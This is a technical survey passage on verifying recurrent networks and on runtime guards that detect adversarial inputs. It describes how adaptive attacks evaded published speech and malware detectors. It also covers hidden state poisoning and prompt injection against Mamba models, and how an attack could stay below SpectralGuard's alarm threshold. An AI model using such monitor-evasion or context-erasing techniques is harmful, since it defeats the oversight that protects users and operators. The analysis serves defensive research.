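A binary string of 200 symbols has at most 602 neighbours one edit away, so a program can try them all. If none wrongly changes the network's answer, that string is certainly robust to one edit. The percentages are still estimates, because they come from randomly chosen strings. True automata are available only for tasks whose rules are already known. If an extracted automaton is used instead, some apparent failures could be the automaton's mistakes.

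### Learning only the violations

Mayr and colleagues avoid false alarms by learning an automaton for the network's violations instead of its whole behaviour. They run L* on a program that accepts a word only if the network accepts it and the requirement forbids it. If the learned automaton accepts anything, at least one membership query must have returned "yes", so L* has already found a real violation. If the automaton accepts nothing and passes a test on random words, the requirement probably holds.

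The requirement can be any program that classifies words, including another network. In one experiment, two networks each passed a check against the same grammar, but a direct comparison showed that they differed and that one wrongly rejected the empty word.

The table combines results from Mayr and colleagues' two papers. The third column gives the average time to the first violation or, if there was none, to the end of the check. The last column gives the average time to extract an automaton for the whole network.

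| Task and requirement | Result | Time | Full extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise controller: no braking without accelerating first | None found | 0.004 s | 68 s |
| Brackets: accept only balanced strings | None found | 0.006 s | 3 s |
| Online shop: no purchase with an empty cart | Violated | 3.9 s | 36 s |
| Online shop: no two purchases in a row | Violated | 81 s | 36 s |
| System logs: no symbol seen only in abnormal logs | Violated | 5.6 s | Not reported |
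| DNA: accept only sequences with a TATA box | None found | 5.2 s | Did not finish |

The shop results were a test of the method because the researchers had planted forbidden sequences in the training data, but they had not planted the error in the log classifier.

### Testing each counterexample on the network

In 2021, Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, in *Property-Directed Verification and Robustness Certification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, described a method that still learns an automaton for the network but checks the requirement after every round. It has four steps:

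1. L* proposes an automaton based on the queries so far.
2. A model checker looks for a word that the automaton accepts and the requirement forbids.
3. If it finds one, the program runs the network on that word. If the network accepts the word, the violation is real and the search ends. Otherwise, L* uses the word to correct the automaton.
4. If the model checker finds nothing, the program draws random words and looks for one that the network accepts and the automaton rejects. Any such word goes back to L*. If there is none, the program reports that the requirement holds, with a stated confidence.

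An early automaton may be crude but can still reveal a real error. The researchers tested this on 30 LSTMs trained to imitate random automata with up to 30 states, using 138 requirements and a ten-minute limit per case.

| Method | Cases with an error found | Average time | Average length of counterexample | Average runs of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 122 | 92 s | 111 | 286,063 |
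| Extract an automaton, then check it | 30 | 444 s | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed verification | 109 | 21 s | 11 | 28,318 |

Property-directed verification clearly beat extraction followed by checking, and its final automata averaged 26 states, compared with 319 for extraction. Random sampling found more errors, though, and the difference in speed is probably a poor measure of how fast each method finds them. As published, the formula for plain sampling required 16.6 million words without an error before reporting success, while the property-directed method's first random test required about 16,600. If sampling ran for the full ten minutes in the 16 cases where it found nothing, those cases account for about 70 seconds of its 92-second average.

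More distinctively, an automaton can show a pattern behind an error. In one case, the network wrongly accepted abcee, and abce formed a loop in the automaton. The researchers repeated the loop up to 100 times before the final e, and the network wrongly accepted every resulting word. They found such loops for 81 of the 109 errors, counting a loop if more than 20 of the 100 repetitions produced a violation. A loop in the automaton suggests that the pattern continues indefinitely, but only the results for the tested repetitions are certain.

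Khmelnitsky and colleagues also trained seven networks to recognise possible chains of contact between people, for tracing infections. The networks averaged 99% accuracy on test data. Property-directed verification found an error in every network, in 0.41 seconds on average. Sampling took 0.48 seconds, and extraction followed by checking took almost 11 minutes. The property-directed counterexamples were all chains of two people, whereas the training chains had 5 to 15, so these counterexamples don't show how often the networks fail on chains of the length they were trained on.

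### What 461 clean samples show

In all of these methods, a violation is certain once the program has run the network on a word that the requirement forbids and the network has accepted it. A conclusion that the requirement holds is only probably correct, because it depends on random samples.

Suppose a network violates a requirement on at least 1% of randomly drawn words. Each draw then misses the violations with probability at most 0.99, so the probability that $n$ independent draws all miss them is at most

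$$(1-0.01)^n \le e^{-0.01n}.$$

The right side falls below 0.01 when $n$ exceeds $\ln(100)/0.01 \approx 460.5$, so if 461 samples show no violation, the violation rate is below 1% with 99% confidence. The exact value, $0.99^n$, already falls below 0.01 at 459 samples. The 99% confidence means that a network with a violation rate of 1% or more would pass this test with a probability of at most 1%. Such a guarantee is called probably approximately correct (PAC). "Approximately" refers to the up to 1% of words that may still be violations, and "probably" refers to the 99% confidence.

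L* may test many automata before one passes, and each test is another chance to pass by luck. Mayr and colleagues therefore increase the sample each time. In round $i$ they draw

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,(i\ln 2 - \ln\delta)$$

words, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated error rate and $1-\delta$ is the confidence. With both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ at 0.01, this gives 530 words in the first round, 600 in the second and 669 in the third. The probability of passing wrongly is at most 0.5% in the first round and halves each time, so the total stays below 1%.

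Estimating a violation rate takes more samples than showing that it is low. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating the rate to within one percentage point with 99% confidence takes 26,492 samples.

These guarantees depend on how the words are drawn. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues tried three ways of drawing words for the fourth step in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* (2022), an extended version of their work. Drawing them from the learned automaton led to 109 errors, choosing letters at random led to 94, and a search that favoured words for which the network's classification was uncertain led to only 30.

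The violation rate is also a share of all the words drawn, including those the network rejects. If a network accepts only one random word in 1,000, its violation rate is at most 0.1%, even if every word it accepts is forbidden. For that network, a bound of 1% gives no information about what share of the accepted words is forbidden.

The same problem affects the definition of robustness that Khmelnitsky and colleagues use. They call a network robust around a word if a random word is unlikely to be both a close variant of it and misclassified. A binary word of 50 letters has about 2.4 million variants with up to five substitutions. A program that picks letters at random has at most about a two in a billion chance of drawing one of them, so a network could misclassify them all and still count as robust at the 1% level. Sampling only from the variants, as the two methods in their comparison did,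 gives a meaningful misclassification rate.

### Why sampling does not cover an attacker

If one word in ten million triggers a violation, 461 random draws have a 0.005% chance of finding one. An attacker can instead search for such a word, using the network's gradients or repeated queries, and then submit it as often as they like. The statistical guarantee still holds for the violation rate on random inputs, but the attacker's success rate may be 100%.

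The log classifier is a real example of this gap. It correctly labelled every abnormal log in a balanced test set of 33,600 logs, about 16,800 of which were abnormal. By the calculation above, the miss rate for logs drawn in the same way would be below 0.03% with 99% confidence. Yet L*, which chooses its queries systematically, took only a few seconds to find sequences that the network classified as normal even though they contained symbols seen only in abnormal logs.

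Even a very large random sample can miss violations, whereas a certificate over a perturbation set rules them out within that set. Showing with 99% confidence that the violation rate is below one in a billion takes about 4.6 billion samples with no violations. There are $2^{50}$ binary words of 50 letters, so a rate just below one in a billion could still mean about a million violations among them.

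### Temporal properties and quantitative answers

Sampling can also be used to check how a network behaves over time. In *Recurrent Neural Network Properties and Their Verification with Monte Carlo Techniques*, Vengertsev and Sherman (2020) model a network as a system that moves from state to state and check two kinds of safety property: state properties, which concern individual states, and temporal properties, which concern the order of events and are written in linear temporal logic. Sampling a small fraction of the model was usually enough to estimate how often state properties held, but temporal properties required up to 20% of the computations. They tested two networks that predict the next character of a text and concluded that neither satisfied the properties often enough to be considered safe.

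*Qualitative and Quantitative Model Checking Against Recurrent Neural Networks* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combines sampling with exact geometry for ReLU networks. The method is used to check whether a property holds for every allowed input (the qualitative problem) and to find how much of the network's output satisfies it (the quantitative problem). For sequences of a fixed length, a temporal formula reduces to linear inequalities. For example, "the input never falls" over three steps becomes $x_1 \le x_2$ and $x_2 \le x_3$. The allowed inputs therefore form one or more polyhedra, which the program propagates through the network.

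The program encloses complicated polyhedra in simpler ones to keep the number of corners manageable. On one network, this cut the running time from about 15 seconds to just over one. If the enlarged output region satisfies the property, the property holds for every allowed input. If part of the region violates it, the program works backward to see whether any allowed input leads there. If it finds one, the violation is certain. A failed search suggests that no such input exists but doesn't prove it, because the program keeps only a limited number of sample points at each backward step.

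To answer the quantitative question, the program draws random points from a box around the outputs, discards those it cannot trace back to an allowed input, and counts how many of the rest satisfy the property. The table shows the results for three temporal properties of tiny networks over three steps.

| Condition on the input | Property of the output | Share of outputs satisfying it |
|---|---|---|
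| The input never falls | The final output favours the second class | 17.4% |
| The second input is at most 0 | The first class's score falls at every step | 69.4% |
| The first input is at most the second | The final output favours the second class | 100% |

Each check took less than half a second, but the networks had random weights and at most six neurons in their hidden layer. The largest network in the other tests had four hidden layers of 7 to 10 neurons.

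The percentages are also easy to misread, because Liang and colleagues define them as shares of the volume of possible outputs, not of inputs. Suppose a network maps inputs from 0 to 0.9 to outputs from 0 to 0.1, and the remaining inputs, up to 1, to outputs from 0.1 to 1. If outputs below 0.1 are unsafe, 90% of the output range is safe, but an input picked uniformly at random gives an unsafe output 90% of the time.

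## Runtime guards for vanilla, LSTM and GRU networks: what they detect

Testing on random inputs before deployment can miss an input that an attacker later finds by searching. A runtime guard may still catch it, because it checks every input the network receives. Some guards compare hidden states or the activations of individual neurons with those seen on ordinary data. Others alter the input slightly, run the network again and check whether the two outputs agree.

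Most of these guards compute a suspicion score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. The detection rate is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs that do. Researchers often summarize performance across all thresholds with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary input. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

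### Comparing traces of the hidden state

A trace is the series of hidden states that a network passes through while it reads an input. Du, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *DeepStellar*, built a guard that compares traces. Real states have thousands of coordinates and hardly ever repeat exactly, so the method simplifies them first:

1. Run the training data through the network and record the state at every step.
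2. Keep only the few directions in which the states vary most.
3. Divide each direction into equal intervals, which gives a grid of cells.
4. Count how often the network moves from each cell to each other cell.

The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next cell depends only on the current one. For the speech recogniser DeepSpeech, dividing each of three directions into ten intervals gives 1,000 cells, and the training recordings visited 595 of them.

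The similarity of two traces is the number of cells that both visit divided by the number that at least one visits. On a coarser grid, recordings of "this book is about science" and "this book is about literature" had a similarity of 0.71. To check a recording, the guard turns the network's transcript back into speech with a text-to-speech program and compares the trace of that speech with the recording's. If an attacker has altered the recording so that the network transcribes it as a different sentence, the two traces should differ. For an image of a digit, the guard compares its trace with those of training images that have the same predicted label. The comparison ignores how often the network moves between cells, so detection doesn't use the chain's probabilities, which are used in a separate method for generating tests.

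The best AUC was 0.89 for DeepSpeech and between 0.93 and 0.97 for three attacks on an LSTM that classifies digits. The paper wrongly describes these figures as the share of adversarial samples detected, and it gives no false-alarm rate. The figures also depend heavily on the grid. With three directions, the AUC for speech fell from 0.89 at ten intervals to 0.50 at eighty, although eighty worked best for digits. The drop for speech is probably because two recordings share too few cells on a very fine grid. The 0.89 is the best result from 26 combinations of grid and similarity measure on the test samples, so a fresh test would probably give a lower figure.

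This version of DeepSpeech has 123 million parameters, about 60 times as many as the largest LSTM in the certification experiments described earlier. A guard can handle a network of this size because it only has to run the network. But the speech test was narrow. Du, Xie and colleagues trained the guard on 100 recordings altered so that DeepSpeech transcribed them as one of eight commands, then tested it on the same 100 recordings altered to produce three new commands. They did not test an adaptive attack.

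### Recording what neurons do in training

The simplest activation monitor stores the lowest and highest value that each neuron in a chosen layer takes on the training data, and raises an alarm if a new input takes any neuron outside its range. Another version stores the patterns of on and off neurons that the training data produces, and raises an alarm at any other pattern. Suppose a neuron counts as on above 0.5, and a training image gives two neurons the values 0.7 and 0.45. The monitor stores "on, off". If a slight change in lighting raises the second value to 0.51, the pattern becomes "on, on", and the monitor raises a false alarm unless some other training image produced that pattern.

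*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) prevents such alarms with the interval bounds that verifiers use. For each training input, the method bounds every monitored neuron over all changes of up to $\Delta$ per input coordinate. If the bounds are 0.6 to 0.8 for the first neuron and 0.4 to 0.55 for the second, the first stays on but the second could be on or off, so the monitor accepts both patterns. No input within $\Delta$ of a training input can therefore raise an alarm.

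The guarantee therefore limits false alarms but does not ensure that the monitor catches attacks. By design, the monitor accepts an adversarial input within $\Delta$ of a training input, even if the network misclassifies it. Only a certificate for the network itself can rule out such a misclassification. Loose bounds make a verifier return "unknown" more often, but they make a monitor accept more patterns and miss more unfamiliar inputs. Cheng found that some monitors with no false alarms raised few warnings at all.

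In a test where a network steered a vehicle on a laboratory race track from camera images, the robust version of the monitor cut the false-alarm rate from 0.62% to 0.125%. At 30 images a second, that would be about two false alarms a minute instead of about eleven. Cheng reports that the monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice about as often as before, but gives no detection rates.

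Cheng designed the monitor for feedforward networks, to detect unfamiliar conditions rather than attacks. A recurrent version would need bounds on the state at every step. Those bounds tend to loosen as a sequence gets longer, so the monitor would accept an increasingly wide range of states.

### Checking a transcript against its own beginning

*Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a consistency check for speech that needs no record of the training data. The check transcribes the first half of a recording separately and compares the result with the first half of the full transcript. For ordinary speech the two nearly match. One full transcript began "then good bye said the rats", and the first half alone gave "then good bye said the raps". For a recording altered to transcribe as "this is an adversarial example", the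 first half alone gave "thes on adequate".

The attacker had tuned the change to the whole recording. DeepSpeech, the network in these tests, read audio in both directions, so removing the second half also changed how it processed the first half. The cut probably disrupts a finely tuned change more than it disrupts ordinary speech.

The guard scored each recording by the share of words that differed, and reached an AUC of 0.936 on one collection of recordings and 0.930 on another. An LSTM trained directly to tell adversarial recordings from ordinary ones reached 0.712 and 0.645. The guard also flagged every sample in a set of songs with hidden commands, but Yang and colleagues do not report how many ordinary songs it would flag.

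Yang and colleagues then tested attacks designed to evade the guard. When the attack accounted for the guard's prefix length, the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.64, depending on how the guard compared the transcripts. Choosing the prefix length at random restored the AUC to 0.89 when the guard compared words, but an attack prepared for three lengths lowered it to 0.79. They concluded that the random version was robust.

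*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) overturned that conclusion. It re-examined this guard and twelve other published defences, and found ways around all thirteen. According to *WaveGuard* (2021), the new attack evaded the prefix check every time with little additional change to the audio. The adaptive attacks in the original tests had been too weak.

Yang and colleagues had found the same weakness in defences that try to clean a recording before it reaches the network, for example by rounding or smoothing the waveform. These defences stopped most ordinary attacks on a classifier of short commands, but attacks on full transcription succeeded 90% to 100% of the time when they took the cleaning into account.

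### Guards for malware classifiers

Some malware classifiers read a program's API calls, which are its requests to the operating system. An attacker can disguise malware by adding calls, but removing calls might break it. In *Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019), Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues compared six kinds of defence for an LSTM that reads windows of 140 calls.

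Their own method, sequence squeezing, merges calls that programs use in similar ways, such as two versions of the function that returns the user's name. This reduces 314 types of call to 157. The guard runs the LSTM on both the original and the squeezed sequence, and flags the input if the two confidence scores differ by more than 0.18, the largest difference on the training data.

Another guard looks for "adversarial signatures", runs of five calls that appear in known adversarial sequences but never in harmless programs. The other defences change the classification instead of raising a separate alarm. One combines nine LSTMs that read different parts of the sequence, a second gives each input the label of the most similar training sequence, and a third uses adversarial training.

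The table shows the share of adversarial sequences that each defence stopped, either because the defence flagged them or because the classifier still labelled them malicious. In the second column, the attacker knows the network but ignores the defence. In the third, the attacker has no access to the network and builds a substitute. The last column shows the false alarm rate on harmless programs, which was 0.89% with no defence.

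| Defence | Known network | Substitute network | Adaptive attack | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence squeezing | 86.96% | 48.57% | 38.76% | 0.99% |
| Nine LSTMs on different parts | 86.27% | 56.79% | 22.72% | 0.84% |
| Most similar training sequence | 88.78% | 56.12% | 11.68% | 1.32% |
| Adversarial signatures | 75.36% | 75.38% | 11.65% | 0.89% |
| Adversarial training | 48.32% | 12.39% | 11.16% | 0.91% |

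According to the paper's summary, the defences cut the attack's success from 99.9% to 15%, but this is roughly true only for the second column. Squeezing stopped fewer than half of the attacks built on a substitute network, although those attackers knew less. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that attacks that transfer between networks may add calls that squeezing does not affect much. An attacker with full knowledge can choose any of these attacks, so the lowest figure in each row matters most. Even that figure may be too high, because the adaptive attack on squeezing was limited to ten rounds.

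Squeezing also stopped 99% of attacks that added calls at random, but those attacks succeeded only 23% of the time with no defence.

Squeezing reportedly lowered accuracy on unaltered programs from 91.81% to 90.81%, which is hard to reconcile with the method. Half of the test programs were harmless, so a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the false alarm rate would lower accuracy by only 0.05 points. The rest of the drop must come from malware that the system newly missed, which a guard that only adds alarms cannot cause. The system may have taken its final label from the squeezed sequence.

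### How many alarms are real

Even a guard with a high detection rate can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a guard detects 98% of attacks and raises false alarms on 6% of ordinary inputs, and one in every 1,000 inputs is an attack. In a million inputs, it catches 980 of the 1,000 attacks and raises 59,940 false alarms on the other 999,000 inputs. Only 980 of its 60,920 alarms, or about 1.6%, are real.

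On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and ordinary inputs, 94% of the same guard's alarms would be real. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of its alarms to be real.

The malware defences do better, but most of their alarms would still be false. If one program in 1,000 were disguised malware and the rest were harmless, about 8% of the alarms from the system with squeezing would be real, or about 4% against adaptive attackers.

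An AUC is not enough for this calculation. Consider two guards with an AUC of 0.93, the prefix check's result on one of its collections:

- One gives 86% of attacks a higher score than any ordinary input and scores the remaining attacks no differently from ordinary inputs. It can detect 86% of attacks without a single false alarm.
- The other gives 86% of ordinary inputs a lower score than any attack, but cannot tell the remaining 14% from attacks. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it detects only 0.7% of attacks.

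A partial detection rate may also be less useful against attackers who can try repeatedly. Rosenberg and colleagues argue that stopping about 85% of attacks is valuable when an attacker wants to use one particular piece of malware, because making another takes time. They concede that a defender would need to detect 100% of attacks if the attacker would be satisfied with getting any one of several pieces through, but they consider this case less realistic. If each attempt has an independent 13% chance of passing, the probability that at least one of 20 attempts passes is 94%.

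### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Detecting an altered input is only slightly easier than classifying it correctly, even though the guard doesn't have to work out the right answer. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector robust up to distance $e$ can be turned into a classifier robust up to $e/2$, although the classifier may be very slow.

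Here a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust around a clean input $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every input within distance $e$, either gives the correct label or rejects. A classifier built from this detector runs it on a possibly altered input $\hat{x}$ and uses the label if the detector gives one. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches within $e/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for an input $x'$ that the detector accepts, and uses the detector's label for $x'$.

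Suppose the attacker has moved $x$ by at most $e/2$. The search must succeed, because $x$ itself is in range and the detector accepts it. Whatever input the search finds also satisfies

$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \tfrac{e}{2} + \tfrac{e}{2} = e.$$

The detector is robust up to $e$ and has accepted $x'$, so its label must be correct.

The search is usually intractable when inputs are vectors of real numbers, but it can be short for text. For example, if a ten-word sentence has six interchangeable words at each position and the detector is robust to any four substitutions, the search has to try at most 1,176 sentences to classify a sentence with up to two substitutions.

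The proof works for any measure of distance that is symmetric and obeys the inequality above, such as the number of substituted words. It does not directly cover the malware setting, where the distance is not symmetric because the attacker can add calls but not remove them.

Tramèr used the theorem to check published claims about 14 detectors, all for images. The claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. One detector's reported results implied 75% accuracy under attack at a distance where the best classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks, and later work broke several of them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) had already bypassed ten detection methods. The check needs a detection rate and a false-alarm rate at the same threshold, so Tramèr left out detectors with only a published AUC.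 The published results for DeepStellar and the prefix check also lack this pair of rates.

The main objection is that the detectors' claims could be true if a slow classifier might be more robust than any fast one. Tramèr concedes that nobody has ruled this out, but argues that a lack of training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. The theorem also concerns worst-case robustness, so a guard that catches only known attacks can still be useful, as long as nobody presents its results as protection against all attacks.

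The theorem has a converse, and it turns a certified classifier into a guard. If a classifier is robust up to $e/2$, a detector that rejects every input with a differently labelled neighbour within $e/2$ is robust up to $e$. A verifier can serve as this detector by rejecting every input it fails to certify.

For a contracting recurrent network, such a guard takes almost no computation. In the earlier example, changing every frame by up to 0.05 could reduce the right class's lead by at most 0.5. Suppose the guard rejects any sequence whose top class leads by 0.5 or less, and a correctly classified clean sequence passes. An attacker who changes every frame of that sequence by up to 0.1 can reduce the right class's lead by at most 1, so the lead stays above −0.5. No wrong class can then lead by more than 0.5, so the guard rejects any altered version that the network gets wrong. It also rejects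 every clean sequence whose top class leads by 0.5 or less.

### When the attacker controls the guard's measurements

The guards above depend on reliable data. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, examines what happens without it in a mobile network run by a learned controller. A monitor hands control to a simpler, verified fallback when the network approaches overload, but many of the monitor's measurements come from handsets that an attacker may own.

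Suppose two sensors measure the load on the same cell, and the attacker controls one of them, but the monitor cannot determine which. If one reads 0.2 and the other 1.4, and overload starts at 1, the monitor cannot determine whether the cell is overloaded. With a third sensor, it could take a majority vote. If the attacker controls $q$ sensors, the monitor needs $2q+1$ sensors in total.

Al-Eryani's theorem extends this to sensors that measure different things in a linear system. The monitor can guarantee safety without interrupting the controller too early if and only if the measurements still determine the state after any $2q$ of them are removed. The theorem assumes noise-free measurements and immediate switching, and its "only if" part also assumes that the controller can push the system in the direction the attacker hides. With noise, the condition is still necessary but no longer guarantees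 safety with certainty.

If the condition fails, safe and unsafe sequences of events can produce identical measurements, and a detector cannot tell them apart however much training data it has. Al-Eryani cites an LSTM that detected 62% to 99% of poisoned measurements, depending on how far the attacker had inflated them. A detector can achieve such results only when poisoned measurements differ from ordinary ones.

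A monitor can still preserve safety by acting on the worst state consistent with its measurements. In a simulation of six cells with a load limit of 1, a monitor that acted on the state the attacker preferred let the load reach 52.9. A monitor that acted on the worst state switched to the fallback at step 13, and the load peaked at 0.58. But an attacker who drives the system close enough to the limit can force that switch at will, so the controller loses availability even though the system stays safe.

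The theorem does not cover recurrent classifiers, but speech guards have a similar weakness. Both the trace comparison and the prefix check depend entirely on a recording the attacker supplies. Al-Eryani's remedy is to add measurements the attacker cannot influence. With three trusted counters inside the base stations, the monitor in the six-cell example could tolerate corruption of all six handset measurements at once.

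## Runtime guards for state space language models: what they detect

Hidden state poisoning uses text to make a Mamba-type model lose the context that came before that text. For example, an attacker could hide a short phrase in a document so that a model asked about the document answers without the information that preceded the phrase. Two guards published in March 2026 check inside a model for signs of this attack. CLASP examines the outputs of the model's layers, and SpectralGuard measures how fast the model's memory fades.

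### How a phrase can erase earlier text

A Mamba layer computes its decay, the fraction of the old state that it keeps at each step, from the input text. After ten tokens, 82% of a stored value remains if the decay is 0.98, but only about 0.0006% remains if it is 0.3, and the layer has no other copy. An attention-only model, or transformer, keeps a separate record of every earlier token, so a phrase can draw attention away from those records but cannot delete them.

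The first tests of the attack, in January 2026, used RoBench-25, a benchmark of 120 abstracts of machine-learning papers with two true-or-false questions each. The model read one abstract, a short phrase and up to six unrelated abstracts, then answered questions about the first. Without a phrase, a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters answered 61.5% of questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Five of seven hand-written phrases lowered its accuracy by 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points. The largest drop removed about 70% of the model's small advantage over guessing.

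Pythia, an attention-only model of the same size, lost no accuracy, but its accuracy was close to chance to begin with. SmolLM3, an attention-only model with three billion parameters, answered almost every question correctly with or without the phrases. It had been trained to follow instructions, and the researchers knew of no comparable Mamba model with such training, so the difference may not be due to architecture alone.

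Jamba-1.7-Mini is a 52-billion-parameter model that combines Mamba and attention layers. None of the seven phrases affected its near-perfect score, but a phrase found by automated search, which contained a special control token, reduced the score to chance. The same phrase had this effect on Pythia, which has no recurrent state, although three instruction-tuned transformers resisted it. Jamba's drop is therefore weak evidence of a problem specific to recurrence.

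A second test used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document for the model to follow. The table shows the average attack success score with and without distracting phrases before the instruction. A score of 1 means complete success.

| Model | Instruction alone | With distracting phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Jamba-1.7-Mini, hybrid | 0.490 | 0.743 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, attention only | 0.403 | 0.510 |
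| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters, attention only | 0.272 | 0.165 |

The phrases helped the attacker most against Jamba, but they also helped against the smaller Llama. Their effect varied between hybrid models too. Nemotron-3-Nano, which has a larger share of attention layers than Jamba, scored at or above its clean level on RoBench-25 after six of the seven phrases.

### CLASP

Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder (2026), in *CLASP*, describe a guard that screens documents before the protected model reads them. It works in four steps:

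1. A separate Mamba model reads the document, and the program records the outputs of 26 of its 64 blocks at every token.
2. The program reduces each token's outputs to 409 numbers. These are 45 individual values that are unusually active on attack phrases, plus 14 summary statistics for each block.
3. XGBoost, a classifier that adds up the results of many decision trees, gives the token a score.
4. The guard flags the document if any token's score passes a threshold.

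The main version uses only the 200 most informative numbers. The classifier scores each token from that token's numbers alone, which is meant to stop it from memorising the training phrases. This safeguard is only partial, because Mamba's output at a token depends on earlier tokens.

The researchers made three copies of each of 2,483 résumés. They left one unchanged, inserted one or two of 15 attack phrases into another, and inserted similar but supposedly harmless phrases at the same places in the third. They report results as F1, which combines precision $p$, the share of alarms that are real, with the detection rate $r$:

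$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p+r}.$$

The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the reported precision, given that about a third of the test documents contained attacks.

| Attack phrases kept out of training | F1 | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 99.4% | 0.4% |
| One phrase, average of 15 runs | 96.9% | 96.3% | 1.1% |
| Direct commands | 94.3% | 93.5% | 2.4% |
| Imitations of system messages | 98.3% | 98.7% | 1.1% |
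| Control tokens and safety wording | 82.2% | 82.6% | 9.2% |

The last three rows, which cover structurally new attacks, average 91.6%. The 96.9% figure comes from test sets that contained both unfamiliar phrases and the 14 phrases used in training. Le Mercier and colleagues also chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on each test set, which a defender cannot do for attacks that have not yet appeared. They warn that a threshold tuned on known phrases will miss more attacks of new kinds.

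If one résumé in 1,000 contained an attack, only about a fifth of alarms would be real, even at the 0.4% false-alarm rate. Common causes of false alarms include semicolons, dashes and the word "I", so Le Mercier and colleagues recommend that a person review every flagged document.

It is also unclear whether CLASP detects memory damage or only suspicious wording. After certain phrases, a common way of extracting Mamba's answers cuts off the first letter, so a scoring program marks every answer wrong. CLASP's training data labels one such phrase as an attack, but when the extraction error is corrected, Mamba's accuracy after that phrase is 59.7%, close to the 61.5% without any phrase. The training data also labels as harmless a phrase assuring the reader that the earlier text is safe and remembered, yet this phrase lowers Mamba's accuracy by 5.4 points, compared with 7.5 for its attack counterpart.

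The same error probably affects the observation that led to CLASP. Across the seven phrases and a clean text, the size of one middle block's output correlated at −0.97 with Mamba's score. But the phrase with the largest output is the one that barely lowers accuracy when scored correctly, which is hard to reconcile with such a strong correlation. Flagging planted phrases can still be useful even if they do no damage, but the results don't show that CLASP would detect memory loss caused by unfamiliar wording.

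CLASP processes 1,032 tokens per second on one GPU with 32 processor cores, or 129 with a single core. At the higher speed, an average résumé takes about 1.2 seconds, and a document of 100,000 tokens would take about a minute and a half.

Le Mercier and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack. They released the trained classifier, so an attacker could try phrases against it privately before submitting one. CLASP also measures a phrase's effect on its own copy of Mamba, so it might miss a phrase that damages only the protected model.

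### SpectralGuard's alarm and theorem

*SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026) monitors the model that is answering the user. It tracks the spectral radius $\rho$ of the state-update matrix, defined as the largest magnitude among its eigenvalues. Mamba's matrix is diagonal, so the radius is the largest decay factor among the channels. After $t$ tokens with the same radius, at most a fraction $\rho^t$ of any old value remains. This fraction falls below 1% after 228 tokens if the radius is 0.98, and after five if it is 0.32.

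The basic guard estimates the radius at every token, keeps the last ten values, and blocks the output if the lowest is below 0.30. Bonetto proves that this rule is "conditionally complete", meaning that it detects every attack that lowers accuracy by more than 20%, provided that every such attack pushes the radius down to the alarm level at least once. The theorem therefore assumes that every effective attack triggers the alarm condition and concludes that the guard will detect it. Similarly, the "soundness" half of the theorem guarantees no false alarms on ordinary inputs that never reach the alarm level.

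The assumption can fail because the radius depends only on the slowest-fading channel. Suppose 15 of a layer's 16 channels have a decay factor of 0.1 and the last has one of 0.99. After two tokens, the first 15 channels have lost 99% of what they held, but the radius is still 0.99. Bonetto acknowledges that an attack could corrupt selected parts of the state without lowering the radius and that the guard would miss it.

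### Thresholds that do not match the measurements

In a memory test on a 130-million-parameter Mamba model, Bonetto found that accuracy was above 80% when the radius was at least 0.95 and below 30% when it was under 0.85. Bonetto puts the critical value at about 0.90. According to these figures, an attacker who held the radius at 0.5 would destroy the model's memory without triggering an alarm set at 0.30.

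Raising the alarm level causes a different problem, because ordinary inputs to the same model averaged 0.98 in one experiment, 0.909 in another and 0.894 in a third, which is below the supposed critical value. The table shows how the alarm level affected detection in a test with simulated attacks.

| Alarm level | Attacks detected | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 63.2% | 0.4% |
| 0.85 | 95.6% | 6.4% |
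| 0.887 | 100% | 32.8% |
| 0.90 | 100% | 56.8% |
| 0.92 | 100% | 100% |

Another test supports the default level of 0.30, but its results contradict the alarm rule. Raising the level to 0.40 reportedly lowered F1 from 1.00 to 0.89 with no false alarms at either level, which would mean that the guard missed more attacks. But under that rule, a higher level can only add alarms on the same inputs, so it can't cause misses.

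A guard that set a threshold on the average radius of a single layer had false-alarm rates of 67% to 72% on models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Its F1 was between 0.591 and 0.650, below the 0.667 that a guard would score by flagging every input in the same balanced data. The threshold could barely separate attacks from ordinary inputs because their average radii differed by less than 0.001.

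Bonetto also scaled down the update matrix whenever its radius exceeded a cap, to try to show that a low radius causes memory loss. The model answered every question correctly without a cap. Its accuracy fell to zero with a cap of 0.99 on all 24 layers, and to 2% with the same cap on only one layer. Lower caps gave similar results, so the experiment shows no threshold at 0.90. It is also hard to reconcile with the experiment in which ordinary inputs had an average radius of 0.98 and the model scored 72.3%. Bonetto argues that capping every token differs from natural variation, but then the cap may disrupt the model in some way other than by causing memory loss.

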